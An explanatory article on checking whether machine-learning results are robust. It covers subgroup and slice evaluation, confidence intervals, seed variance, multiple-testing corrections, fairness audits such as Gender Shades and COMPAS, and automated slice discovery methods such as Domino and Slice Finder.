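# Subgroup Evaluation, Stress Tests under Distribution Shift and Random-Seed Variance: Checking Whether a Machine-Learning Result Is Robust

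## What does a single average test score leave out?

Robustness evaluation in machine learning checks whether a model's measured performance holds for particular groups of cases, on data from new sources, and when someone trains the model again. A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Given enough labelled scans or emails, it learns to label new ones. Developers usually summarise its performance in a single number, the average score on a set of test cases. This number is easy to compute and compare. But it averages over unlike cases, comes from one source of data, and usually describes one trained copy of the model, so a good average doesn't rule out serious failures.

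### How a model gets its score

A training pipeline is the whole procedure that turns data into a model. It combines training examples, a model design, hyperparameters, and an optimiser, which is an algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) until the predictions fit the examples. Hyperparameters are settings such as the size of each adjustment. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe the pipeline as two steps, in which a search picks the hyperparameters and then the optimiser sets the weights to produce one model. Both steps involve random choices, so two complete executions, or runs, on the same data generally give somewhat different models.

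Developers score a model on labelled data that they kept out of training. In the usual procedure, described in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018), they set aside a random third of the examples, train the model on the rest, and then have it label the examples they set aside. Accuracy is the fraction of these labels that are correct. Scoring the model on its training examples would inflate the figure, because a model can memorise them without learning anything that applies to new cases. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that the field depends on.

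Testing models on unseen data became a norm partly because of funding. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the norm to DARPA, the US defence research agency. DARPA had spent years funding translation and vision research that didn't deliver what it promised, and in the late 1980s it began to judge projects by their scores on unseen data.

Why should a score on old cases apply to new ones? Freiesleben and Zezulka lay out the argument. The error on the test set is the average

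R̂ = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of cases, f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for case i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. Accuracy is then 1 − R̂. What people want to know is the expected error R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over every case the same source could produce. R̂ is a sound estimate of R if the test data played no part in building the model, if the cases are independent draws from one unchanging source (in the jargon, "independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.), and if there are enough of them.

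It has become hard to keep test data out of training when language models train on much of the public web. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a programme that scores models on data their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) explains that under the i.i.d. assumption, when training and test cases come from the same source, every correlation present in training reappears in the test. A model that recognises a disease partly from the make of the scanner will therefore score well on held-back scans from the same hospital, because the same scanners produced them. A test set from the same source as the training data is called an in-distribution test set.

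### A weak slice inside a good average

A slice is a subgroup of the data defined by a shared property. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, write slices as combinations of feature values, such as "country = Germany and gender = male". If slices do not overlap and together cover the test set, overall accuracy is exactly the sum of the slice accuracies, each weighted by the slice's share of the cases:

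A = (n₁/n)·a₁ + (n₂/n)·a₂ + … + (n_K/n)·a_K

Here K is the number of slices, n_k the number of cases in slice k, and a_k the accuracy on it. A slice with 2% of the cases has 2% of the influence on the score, however much it matters to the people in it. Take a test of 10,000 cases on which a model reaches 95%:

| | Cases | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small slice | 200 | 140 | 70% |
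| Everything else | 9,800 | 9,360 | 95.5% |
| Whole test | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95% |

The model is wrong on 30% of the slice and about 4.5% of everything else, a nearly sevenfold difference in error rate. Yet raising its accuracy on the slice to 95.5%, to match the rest, would raise the overall score by only half a percentage point. A model with 95% accuracy on both parts would have the same overall score as this one does now.

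Chung and colleagues describe a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measure log loss, a penalty that grows as the model puts more confidence in wrong answers. The loss was 0.35 over about 30,000 people, which a developer might well accept, but it was 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

The remedy is subgroup evaluation, which means computing the score for each slice and looking at the lowest, the worst-slice performance. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that standard leaderboards rarely report these scores. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) make subgroup results a condition of validity for research that uses language models in place of human survey respondents. They reject the view, held by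 some researchers, that subgroup scores are a matter of fairness separate from the technical result. The weighted sum supports their position, because a reader without the slice scores cannot know whom the 95% describes.

### Different data, or a lucky run

The same sum shows why a test score may not hold once the model is in use. Suppose the difficult slice makes up 2% of the test but 40% of the cases at a new site. If the model and its accuracy on each slice stay the same, overall accuracy at that site is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 95.5%, or about 85%. This is a mild form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. Anyone who knows the slice accuracies and the new proportions can correct for it with this calculation.

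Other shifts can't be corrected for in this way. The new site may have kinds of case that the test set never contained, or a correlation the model relied on may no longer hold, as when a hospital replaces its scanners. Then the slice accuracies themselves change, and the old test data can't show by how much. Researchers check for this with a stress test, an evaluation designed to examine behaviour that the in-distribution test set does not cover.

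A single score can also mislead because of chance in training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained one Greek-language configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. A team that ran only one of these would have reported that score as its result. To check a claimed improvement, researchers can repeat the training with other seeds and see whether the improvement remains.

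Luck and shift can also combine: a pipeline is underspecified if it can return models with equal in-distribution scores and different behaviour elsewhere.

### What a seed controls

Computers usually produce "random" choices with a deterministic formula, and the seed is the number that starts it off. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) lists what these choices affect in a neural network: the initial weights, which examples go into each small batch during training, and which units are temporarily switched off under a technique called dropout. In some pipelines the seed also selects the training examples from a larger pool. There is no reason to expect one seed to beat another before trying both. Fixing the seed doesn't guarantee an identical model, because software and hardware can also introduce differences.

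For language models, "seed" has a second meaning, which often causes confusion. These models often pick each word of an answer at random from a set of likely words, so a trained model can give different answers to the same question. An evaluation seed fixes those picks. *Projected Distillation* (2026), which is about a method for teaching models to solve hard problems, reports both kinds of variation. Models trained with three different seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Resampling the answers of one trained model typically changed its score on the larger test suites by about 0.006. An error bar based on resampled answers is therefore almost no help in predicting how another training run would score.

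A single average test score leaves out three sources of variation. Training-run variance is the variation between models trained identically except for the random seed. Prediction noise occurs when a finished model gives different answers to the same question. Data noise arises because a test contains only a finite sample of questions. These sources can interact. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) finds that runs with substantial variance on a test set can differ little on the distribution it was drawn from.

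### Spread and precision

The standard deviation measures how far individual values typically lie from their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The standard error measures the expected size of the random error in the average itself. Habibzadeh (2025), in *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*, illustrates both with blood sugar. In a sample of 36 people, the mean is 106 mg/dL and the standard deviation is 30, so many individuals lie well away from 106. The standard error is 30/√36 = 5. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, here from 96 to 116. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true population mean.

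Averaging scores over several training runs reduces random variation because lucky and unlucky runs partly cancel. If the runs are independent and each run's score has variance σ² (the standard deviation squared), the sum of k scores has variance kσ². Dividing the sum by k to get the average divides the variance by k², which leaves σ²/k, so the standard error of the average is σ/√k. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error is 1 point for 4 runs, 0.5 points for 16 and 0.2 points for 100.

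The hundred-and-first run will still typically land about 2 points from the average. The spread between runs is a property of the pipeline, so more runs measure it more precisely but don't reduce it. The gap between the best and worst runs seen so far tends to widen as runs are added. This spread matters to anyone who will use a single run. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) repeatedly trained a detector of false statements in AI-generated answers. Most runs scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, several of them near chance. The mean lay between the two groups, at a score almost no run achieved. More runs would have given a more precise estimate of that mean, but the mean would not have described what a user gets any better.

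The √k rule also assumes that the runs are independent. Bouthillier and colleagues note that researchers commonly tune the hyperparameters once and reuse them in every run, so any good or bad luck in that choice affects all the runs. If ρ is the correlation between runs and v is the variance of one run's score, the variance of the average is v/k + ((k − 1)/k)·ρv. As k grows, this approaches ρv rather than zero. At a correlation of 0.25, the standard error of the average stays above half the standard deviation of one run's score, however many runs are averaged.

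For one finished model, the repeated unit is the test question. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy a on n independent questions is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 95% accuracy on 10,000 cases, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 94.6% to 95.4%. This interval is valid for the average, but it doesn't reveal the slice where accuracy is 70%.

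Whether evaluators need this interval depends on what they want to measure. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions, so a clear difference between two models on a benchmark can become unclear for the wider population. Many reports give no interval, and *evalci* (2026), which presents software for computing intervals, observes that the literature has largely treated a noisy estimate as a fixed measurement.

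### A claim about a model and a claim about a method

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, distinguished between evaluating a classifier and evaluating a learning algorithm. This distinction determines which of these errors matter. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it into every unit, so it needs to know how accurate that classifier is. An email company whose product learns each user's junk mail ships a learning algorithm that will train a new classifier for every customer, so it needs to know how well the algorithm does across many trainings, most of which have not happened yet.

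Judging a trained model and judging a training method require different evidence. Dietterich names four sources of variation: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels. A large enough test set deals with the choice of test data, and the analysis must also allow for mislabelled cases. Measuring the effects of training data and internal randomness requires running the algorithm several times. A lucky run is no problem for the blood-cell company, provided it tests the model on fresh data, because it sells that model. But the score from that run is misleading when a paper offers it as proof that the training method is better.

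Many users today are in the email company's position but lack the evidence they need. Fine-tuning services, which adapt an existing model to a customer's data, run the same procedure again for each customer. Choi and colleagues surveyed the documentation of 300 fine-tuned language models on the sharing site Hugging Face and found three that reported results from more than one training run. In their random sample, over half listed a fixed seed, usually 42.

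Researchers disagree about how much to vary between runs. Bethard argues that if only the seed changes and the hyperparameters stay fixed, the runs sample a small and biased part of the models a method can produce, and that a comparison of methods should vary the hyperparameters too. That is right if the claim is about the method under any reasonable settings. For a customer who will rerun one fixed recipe, the variation between seeds is more relevant.

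Training with more random seeds does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test cases. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares a network that has memory with one that lacks it on tasks set in small grid-shaped maps. Detecting a 10-point difference in how often the two learn the task would take 93 seeds, and a 5-point difference would take 369. Claims about maps outside the test panel also depend on how many maps are tested. With 64 test maps, the uncertainty from the choice of maps alone exceeded a target of ±5 points for the network without memory, so no number of training runs could reach that precision without more maps.

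## How is performance measured on named subgroups, and how certain is each number?

Subgroup evaluation starts with choosing which subgroups to report, and this choice determines which failures it can find. The subgroups people most want to know about are often the smallest, so their scores are the least certain.

### Choosing slices and summarising them

The easiest subgroups to define use recorded attributes, such as a patient's age or the make of a scanner. They need no extra labelling, but they miss any distinction that the dataset doesn't record. Experts can add finer categories. For example, a radiologist might label each test image of a hip fracture by where the bone broke. Evaluators also group cases by difficulty, for instance by separating out fractures so faint that a doctor could miss them. Difficulty has to be judged independently of the model, because a subgroup made up of cases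 the model got wrong has low accuracy by construction.

Evaluators can also combine attributes, because a model may do tolerably well on women and on older patients but badly on older women. The number of subgroups grows quickly. For example, four ethnic groups, four age bands and two sexes make 32 subgroups.

Evaluators usually summarise results as the worst slice's performance, the gap between two slices (one score minus the other) or the ratio of their error rates. Gaps and ratios can give different impressions. Error rates of 1% and 3% differ by two points, as do 20% and 22%, but the first ratio is 3 and the second is 1.1. A gap can also close because the better slice got worse. The safest practice is to publish each slice's score with its number of cases.

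### Gender Shades

The best-known evaluation of intersecting subgroups is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), an audit of commercial software that labels faces as male or female. It compared error rates by sex and skin type together, which existing face datasets made difficult. For example, only 22 of the 500 people (4.4%) in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin type, and the top three types counted as darker. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set, about 270 people.

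In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces each product mislabelled.

| | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
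| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who looked only at overall accuracy would have seen figures between 88% and 94%. In the Face++ row, the error rate was lower for darker-skinned men than for any other group. The 16.5% error rate for all darker-skinned faces would instead suggest a general problem with dark skin, which is why performance should also be measured on intersections of skin tone and gender.

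For IBM, the error rates of the worst and best groups differ by 34.4 percentage points, and their ratio is about 116. The ratio is fragile because an error rate of 0.3% on roughly 385 lighter-skinned men is one misclassified face, and a second mistake would have halved the ratio. For Microsoft, the ratio is undefined because its best group had no errors.

Differences in image quality can't account for the whole gap. The European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and resolution and covered a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product made errors only on darker-skinned women in this set, misclassifying 23.8% of them. Buolamwini and Gebru also didn't attribute the gap to skin colour alone, because it may go along with facial shapes or styles of dress and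 hair that were rare in the training data.

By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions. On the same portraits, which the companies had not received, the gap in error rates between the worst and best groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's product, which was not in the original audit, mislabelled 31% of darker-skinned women. IBM measured its new error rate for darker-skinned women at 3.5%, while outside auditors measured 17%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, so the two figures cover different sets of faces.

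### Slices hidden inside a diagnosis

In medicine, the subgroup that matters may have no label. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) describe how a category such as "lung cancer" contains several visually and clinically distinct kinds of case. They call the presence of such unrecognised subsets "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

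One of their examples is a hip-fracture detector built on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Its sensitivity, the share of real fractures it detected, was 98.1% on the full set of 643 fractures. A radiologist on the team then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 91.1% on the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% on the 38 subtle ones.

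The team's chest X-ray result is more worrying. They used a public collection of 112,120 images and a published type of model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled the test images for drains and compared the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the positive test cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients doctors had already treated. The model was much weaker on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

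Both of these methods depend on people. An expert who lists categories in advance can include only the ones they think of, and someone reading through errors can miss a rare but dangerous kind of case. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes slicing by recorded attributes as the standard approach in medical imaging, but one that can't detect failures caused by properties of the image signal that clinical records don't contain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) presents a method for finding relevant subgroups when the records are incomplete, and other researchers search automatically for unnamed slices where a model performs poorly.

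### How certain is the score of one slice?

The slice in the earlier example had 200 cases and an accuracy of 70%. Its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The same accuracy on other numbers of cases gives these intervals:

| Cases in the slice | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 25 | 52% to 88% |
| 200 | 64% to 76% |
| 800 | 67% to 73% |
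| 2,000 | 68% to 72% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many cases. If a subgroup makes up 2% of the population, a random test set needs 100,000 cases to include 2,000 from that subgroup. Deliberately collecting extra cases from the subgroup, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, is usually cheaper. The evaluator must then weight each subgroup by its real share of the population when computing an overall average.

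The gap between two slices' scores has its own standard error. If the slices have no cases in common, it is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. In the earlier example, the gap of 25.5 points between the slice and the other cases has an interval from about 19 to 32. The evaluator can therefore be confident that the model performs worse on the slice, though the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

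The usual formula is unreliable when a slice is small and its score is near 0% or 100%. Microsoft's product made no errors on the South African portraits of lighter-skinned women, so the formula gives an interval of zero width. But there were only about 27 such portraits, and a product with a true error rate of 10.5% would get all 27 right 5% of the time. Wilson's interval, which contains all the true rates compatible with the observed one, avoids this problem. For the 38 subtle hip fractures, Wilson's interval runs from about 76% to 96%.

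All these intervals describe one trained model, and slice scores can also move when someone retrains it with another seed.

### What changes with forty slices?

Testing a slice at the 5% level carries a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong. If an evaluator tests 40 independent slices and the model is weak on none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%, and the average number of false alarms is two.

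Worst-slice performance has the same problem. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on each of 40 slices of 100 cases, each score has a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest score will typically be around 71%. The worst slice's low score is partly due to chance, so the evaluator needs fresh cases from that slice to get an unbiased score.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of slices, so the evaluator tests each of the 40 at 0.125%. The interval for the 200-case slice then widens to about 60% to 80%. The correction is valid for any set of slices, but it makes the intervals wider than necessary when slices overlap. "Women" and "women over 80" share cases, so their errors tend to be correlated, and there are fewer separate chances of a false alarm than there are slices.

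### Bounds that hold for every slice at once

Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, estimate the necessary margin from the data. They define the disparity for a group G as

ε(G) = E[L | G] − θ,

where L is the score on one case (for example, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one), E[L | G] is its average over the group, and θ is a target such as the overall accuracy. The value measured on the test set is ε̂(G). Their procedure has five steps:

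1. Fix the groups and compute ε̂(G) for each one.
2. Draw a new test set of the same size at random from the original, with replacement, so that some cases appear twice and others not at all. Statisticians call this the bootstrap.
3. Recompute every group's disparity on the new set and measure how far it moved. Rescale the movements so that tiny groups don't dominate, and record the largest.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find t*, the value that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.
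5. For each group, report the lower bound ε̂(G) − t*·ŝ(G)/p(G)², where p(G) is the group's share of the test set and ŝ(G) is the rescaling factor from step 3.

For all but the smallest groups, ŝ(G) is roughly proportional to p(G)^(3/2), so the margin follows the usual square-root rule and is proportional to 1/√p(G). Step 3 records the largest movement over all groups, so a margin that covers it is wide enough for every group. Redrawing whole cases also preserves the overlaps between groups, which the Bonferroni correction does not account for. The guarantee is exact only for large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold simultaneously 90% of the time did so in 84% of trials with 100 test cases and 88% with 1,600.

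Such bounds suit an evaluator who wants to certify that no group falls far below the target. An evaluator looking for problems can tolerate a few mistaken flags, so for this case Cherian and Candès control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The evaluator computes a p-value for each of the m groups (the probability of a disparity at least this large if the true one were within tolerance) and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 10%, the evaluator uses the Benjamini–Hochberg rule, which flags the groups with the k smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the k-th p-value is at most 10% × k/m.

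They applied this to COMPAS, a tool that rates US defendants' risk of reoffending, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of people who were rated high-risk among those who did not reoffend, was more than 5 percentage points above average. Earlier work had found a higher rate for African-American defendants than for white ones. The new audit traced the higher rate to younger African-American defendants and also flagged nearly every group of under-25s.

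The 5-point tolerance matters because, with enough data, a test can detect even a trivial gap. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore has the auditor decide in advance which direction counts as harm and how large a gap is acceptable, and then test whether the true gap exceeds that limit.

### Borrowing data from related slices

Valid bounds are little help when a subgroup has almost no cases. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) describe a test set of hospital records from 5,000 patients with diabetes. It included 2,689 women, of whom 620 were over 80, and only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 groups defined by ethnicity, age and sex had fewer than 25 patients.

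The results for older Hispanic men and older white women do carry some information about older Hispanic women. The simplest way to use related groups is to pull each slice's score towards the average of all slices:

estimate = average + w × (slice score − average), with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

Here σ is the standard error of the slice's score and τ is the spread of the true scores across slices. Suppose the slices average 90% and τ is 5 points. A slice that scores 70% on 200 cases gets an estimate of 76%. If it has only 25 cases, the estimate is 85%, because a sample that small is weak evidence that the slice is unusual.

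In the Apple paper *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) use a more detailed version for classifiers that output a score, such as a predicted risk. They fit a second statistical model to all groups together, predicting the classifier's score from the true outcome, the group and other facts about the person. They then check its predictions on held-out cases against a smoothed histogram of each group's own scores. If the model does worse than the histogram, they revise it or go back to the plain estimate. Otherwise, they simulate many scores for each group, compute the metric from those, and use a bootstrap to get the interval.

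Researchers tested the method on records of 96,229 hospital admissions, comparing estimates from samples of 5,000 with results on the full data. Estimates improved most for the smallest groups, although the intervals were slightly too narrow. In a separate simulation, a second model that left out real interactions between attributes estimated the AUC less accurately than the plain method, a problem that the check on held-out cases detected.

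The structured regression of Herlihy and colleagues models the metric directly. It therefore also works for systems without such a score, such as speech recognisers judged by how many words they get wrong. If Z_a is the plain score for group a, they choose the coefficients θ₀ and θ that minimise

Σ (1/σ_a²)·(θ₀ + θ·φ_a − Z_a)² + λ·Σ|θ_j|.

The vector φ_a describes the group, with an entry for each ethnicity, age band and sex, one for each of the 32 combinations, and some clinical averages. Dividing by σ_a² gives noisy groups less weight. The second sum penalizes large coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. At λ = 0 the fit reproduces the plain scores, and at a very large λ every group gets the same estimate. A value in between is chosen by fitting on part of the data and checking on the rest.

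On the diabetes records, the regression's estimates were clearly more accurate than the plain scores and those from Miller and colleagues' method, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The simple shrinkage above did about as well on average, but it has no standard procedure for confidence intervals. The regression's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the plain ones and contained the true value about as often as they should. This is a modest gain, and the estimate for a group of six patients is still very uncertain.

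Borrowing can also make the worst group's failure look milder, because it pulls a small group's score towards those of related groups even when that group really is different. The estimates are useful for deciding where to collect more data, but a claim that no group falls below some standard needs the simultaneous bounds or more cases.

### Is a gap a defect of the model?

A large and statistically well-supported gap between subgroups may not be a fault in the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible predictor generally performs differently on different groups, however much data it learned from.

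Suppose the best possible predictor is right 95% of the time for patients with clear test results and 70% of the time for patients with ambiguous ones. If 80% of patients in group A and 40% in group B have clear results, the best possible accuracy is 90% in group A and 80% in group B, a gap that comes entirely from the mix of cases.

Different base rates have a similar effect. When an outcome is more common in one group, a model whose risk estimates are accurate for both groups will usually have unequal false positive rates. The model can then look worse for a group on one metric and better on another. COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for African-American defendants. But Cherian and Candès also certified, with 90% confidence, that among people rated high-risk, the reoffending rate was at least 1.87 points higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants. A high-risk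 rating was therefore, if anything, more often correct for African-American defendants.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to separate the effect of the mix of cases from other causes. They reweight the whole population to match the group's distribution of some variable V, then subtract the reweighted score from the group's actual score. In the example, V is the type of test result. Reweighted to 40% clear results, the whole population would also score 80%, so the difference would be zero. A difference would remain if the model did worse on ambiguous cases from group B than on those from group A.

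The right V depends on why the groups differ:

- If the groups have different kinds of case but the same case leads to the same outcome in both, controlling for the model's inputs explains the gap.
- If the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both, controlling for the outcome explains it, provided the model doesn't use group membership.
- If the same inputs imply different risks in different groups, neither control is enough. Controlling for the model's own risk score then tests whether a given score means the same thing in each group.

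In US census data, the inputs explained much of the gaps between ethnic groups when the task was to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They generally did not explain the gaps when the task was to predict who has public health insurance, and including each person's ethnic group as an input to that model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that a poor model that ignores group membership can pass it as easily as the best possible model, because it may do equally badly on ambiguous cases from both groups. A better model might therefore still shrink a gap that hard cases seem to explain. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes earlier work that splits a gap into bias, variance and noise to find out what would reduce it. More training data should shrink the part due to variance, while reducing the part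 due to noise requires more informative inputs.

If another model does better on the same cases, that is the most direct evidence that the cases are not inherently too hard to classify. In the 2018 results, new versions of the products that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested made far fewer errors on the same portraits. This shows that much of the gap they found was not caused by faces that were inherently too hard to classify.

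Wrong labels can produce a gap too. In a third dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an AUC of 0.76 for degenerative joint disease against 0.91 overall. But the dataset's labels marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the model was trained and scored on many wrong labels. An evaluator should have experts recheck a sample of labels in any weak slice before attributing the gap to the model. Pfohl and colleagues warn that if the test data are systematically unrepresentative, both the raw and the controlled comparisons may be invalid without assumptions about how the cases were selected.

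A gap can still do harm after it has been explained. Herlihy and colleagues point out that if a speech recogniser fails one group of speakers because of poor recordings, those speakers still get worse service. In that case, engineers need to work on the audio.

### Slicing a language-model leaderboard

The same methods apply to rankings of language models. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sliced the data behind LMArena (now Arena), a site where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The dataset contains 135,634 judgments on 53 models from April to July 2025. Those models are now old, but the effect of the slicing is still instructive.

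The team had a language model describe the topic of each prompt, sorted these descriptions into 400 clusters and grouped the clusters into 53 broader categories, with corrections by hand. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and software. For each category, the team ranked the models by win rate, adjusting rates from small samples towards the average. They then compared each category's ranking with the overall ranking using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering, but 0.70 for web frontend work and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. In data processing, three of Anthropic's Claude models were in the top five, although none of the eight in the dataset made the overall top 20.

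A low correlation doesn't prove that a category is special, because chance can also change the ranking on a small slice. Comparing the category with random sets of prompts of the same size would show how much of the disagreement is noise. The noise grows as the slices get finer. Jung and colleagues found that the intervals of two models overlapped more often when they used more clusters, and they settled on 400 as a compromise.

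Multiple testing also matters, because 53 models and 400 clusters give 21,200 possible comparisons, of which about 1,000 would look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. The model MiniMax-M1 won 138 mathematics comparisons and lost 30, which is more than eight standard errors from its win rate elsewhere and remains significant after any reasonable correction. Within mathematics, the gap was 5.4 standard errors for algebra and 4.2 for advanced number theory. A Bonferroni correction for all 21,200 comparisons requires about 4.7, so of these two only the algebra result would remain significant.

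The votes also measure quality imperfectly. Jung and colleagues looked at mathematics questions with a definite answer that one model got right and the other got wrong. Visitors had picked the right answer only 74% of the time. A high rank in the mathematics slice partly reflects a style of explanation that people like. Someone who needs correct calculations would learn more from a slice scored against known answers.

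## How are weak subgroups found when nobody has named them?

The radiologist noticed the missing chest drains by reading through a model's mistakes and asking what they had in common. Slice discovery automates part of this work. An algorithm searches labelled data for high-error groups that nobody named in advance, and a person or a language model then describes each group.

### What counts as finding a slice

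Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, state the problem formally. The algorithm receives a trained classifier h and a set of labelled cases. The cases include some weak slices, each matching a concept that an expert would recognise, but nothing in the data marks them. If S = 1 for the cases in a slice and ℓ is a performance score such as accuracy, the slice is weak when

E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 1] < E[ℓ(h(X), Y) | S = 0] − ε,

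where ε is the smallest drop that matters (10 points in their experiments). The algorithm returns slicing functions, each of which takes a case and outputs 1 if the case belongs to a certain group and 0 if not. It succeeds if every weak slice S has a slicing function ψ with

P(S = 1 | ψ(X, Y) = 1) > β,

so that more than a share β of the returned group really belongs to the slice.

A useful group must have a high error rate and be coherent, meaning that one human concept unites it. Either is easy to achieve alone. The set of all mistakes has an error rate of 100% but usually no common theme, while "photos taken outdoors" is coherent but may have ordinary accuracy. A group can meet both requirements without covering the whole slice it comes from. For example, ten cases from a slice of a thousand can meet them even if they are unlike the other 990.

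### Slice Finder: searching a table

Chung and colleagues built Slice Finder for tables, where a slice is a combination of conditions on the columns. It cuts numeric columns into ranges and pools rare values. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of columns, so the search starts with short descriptions and lengthens them only when it has to:

1. List every slice defined by a single condition.
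2. Compute each slice's effect size, φ = √2 · (L_S − L_R)/√(σ_S² + σ_R²). Here L_S and L_R are the average losses in the slice and in the rest of the data, and σ_S² and σ_R² are the variances of the individual losses. At φ = 1, the two groups differ by about one standard deviation.
3. Take the slices whose effect size reaches a chosen threshold, largest first, and test each with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances.
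4. Report the slices that pass.
5. Add one more condition to each slice that failed either check, skip any slice that lies inside a reported one, and return to step 2. Stop after k reports.

A search like this can test thousands of slices, so it must guard against false alarms. The Bonferroni correction becomes very strict over so many tests, and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule requires the number of tests in advance. Chung and colleagues instead use α-investing, which starts with a budget of tolerated error, uses some of it on each test and regains some whenever a test yields a discovery. This limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. They use the whole remaining budget on each test because they assume that most real weaknesses turn up early in the search.

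This protection is weaker than it looks because Slice Finder runs the t-test only on slices that have already shown a large effect in the same data. Slices whose effect is large by chance are therefore over-represented among those it tests, especially among the small ones.

On the census data, the top five results were married people living with their spouse (14,065 people, effect size φ = 0.58), husbands, wives, and two groups that each shared a single capital-gain value (94 and 67 people, φ = 0.87 and 0.94). The first three describe largely the same people. The roughly 400 people with doctorates had a high average loss, but individual losses varied so much that their effect size was only 0.33, below the 0.4 threshold Chung and colleagues used in their comparisons on these data.

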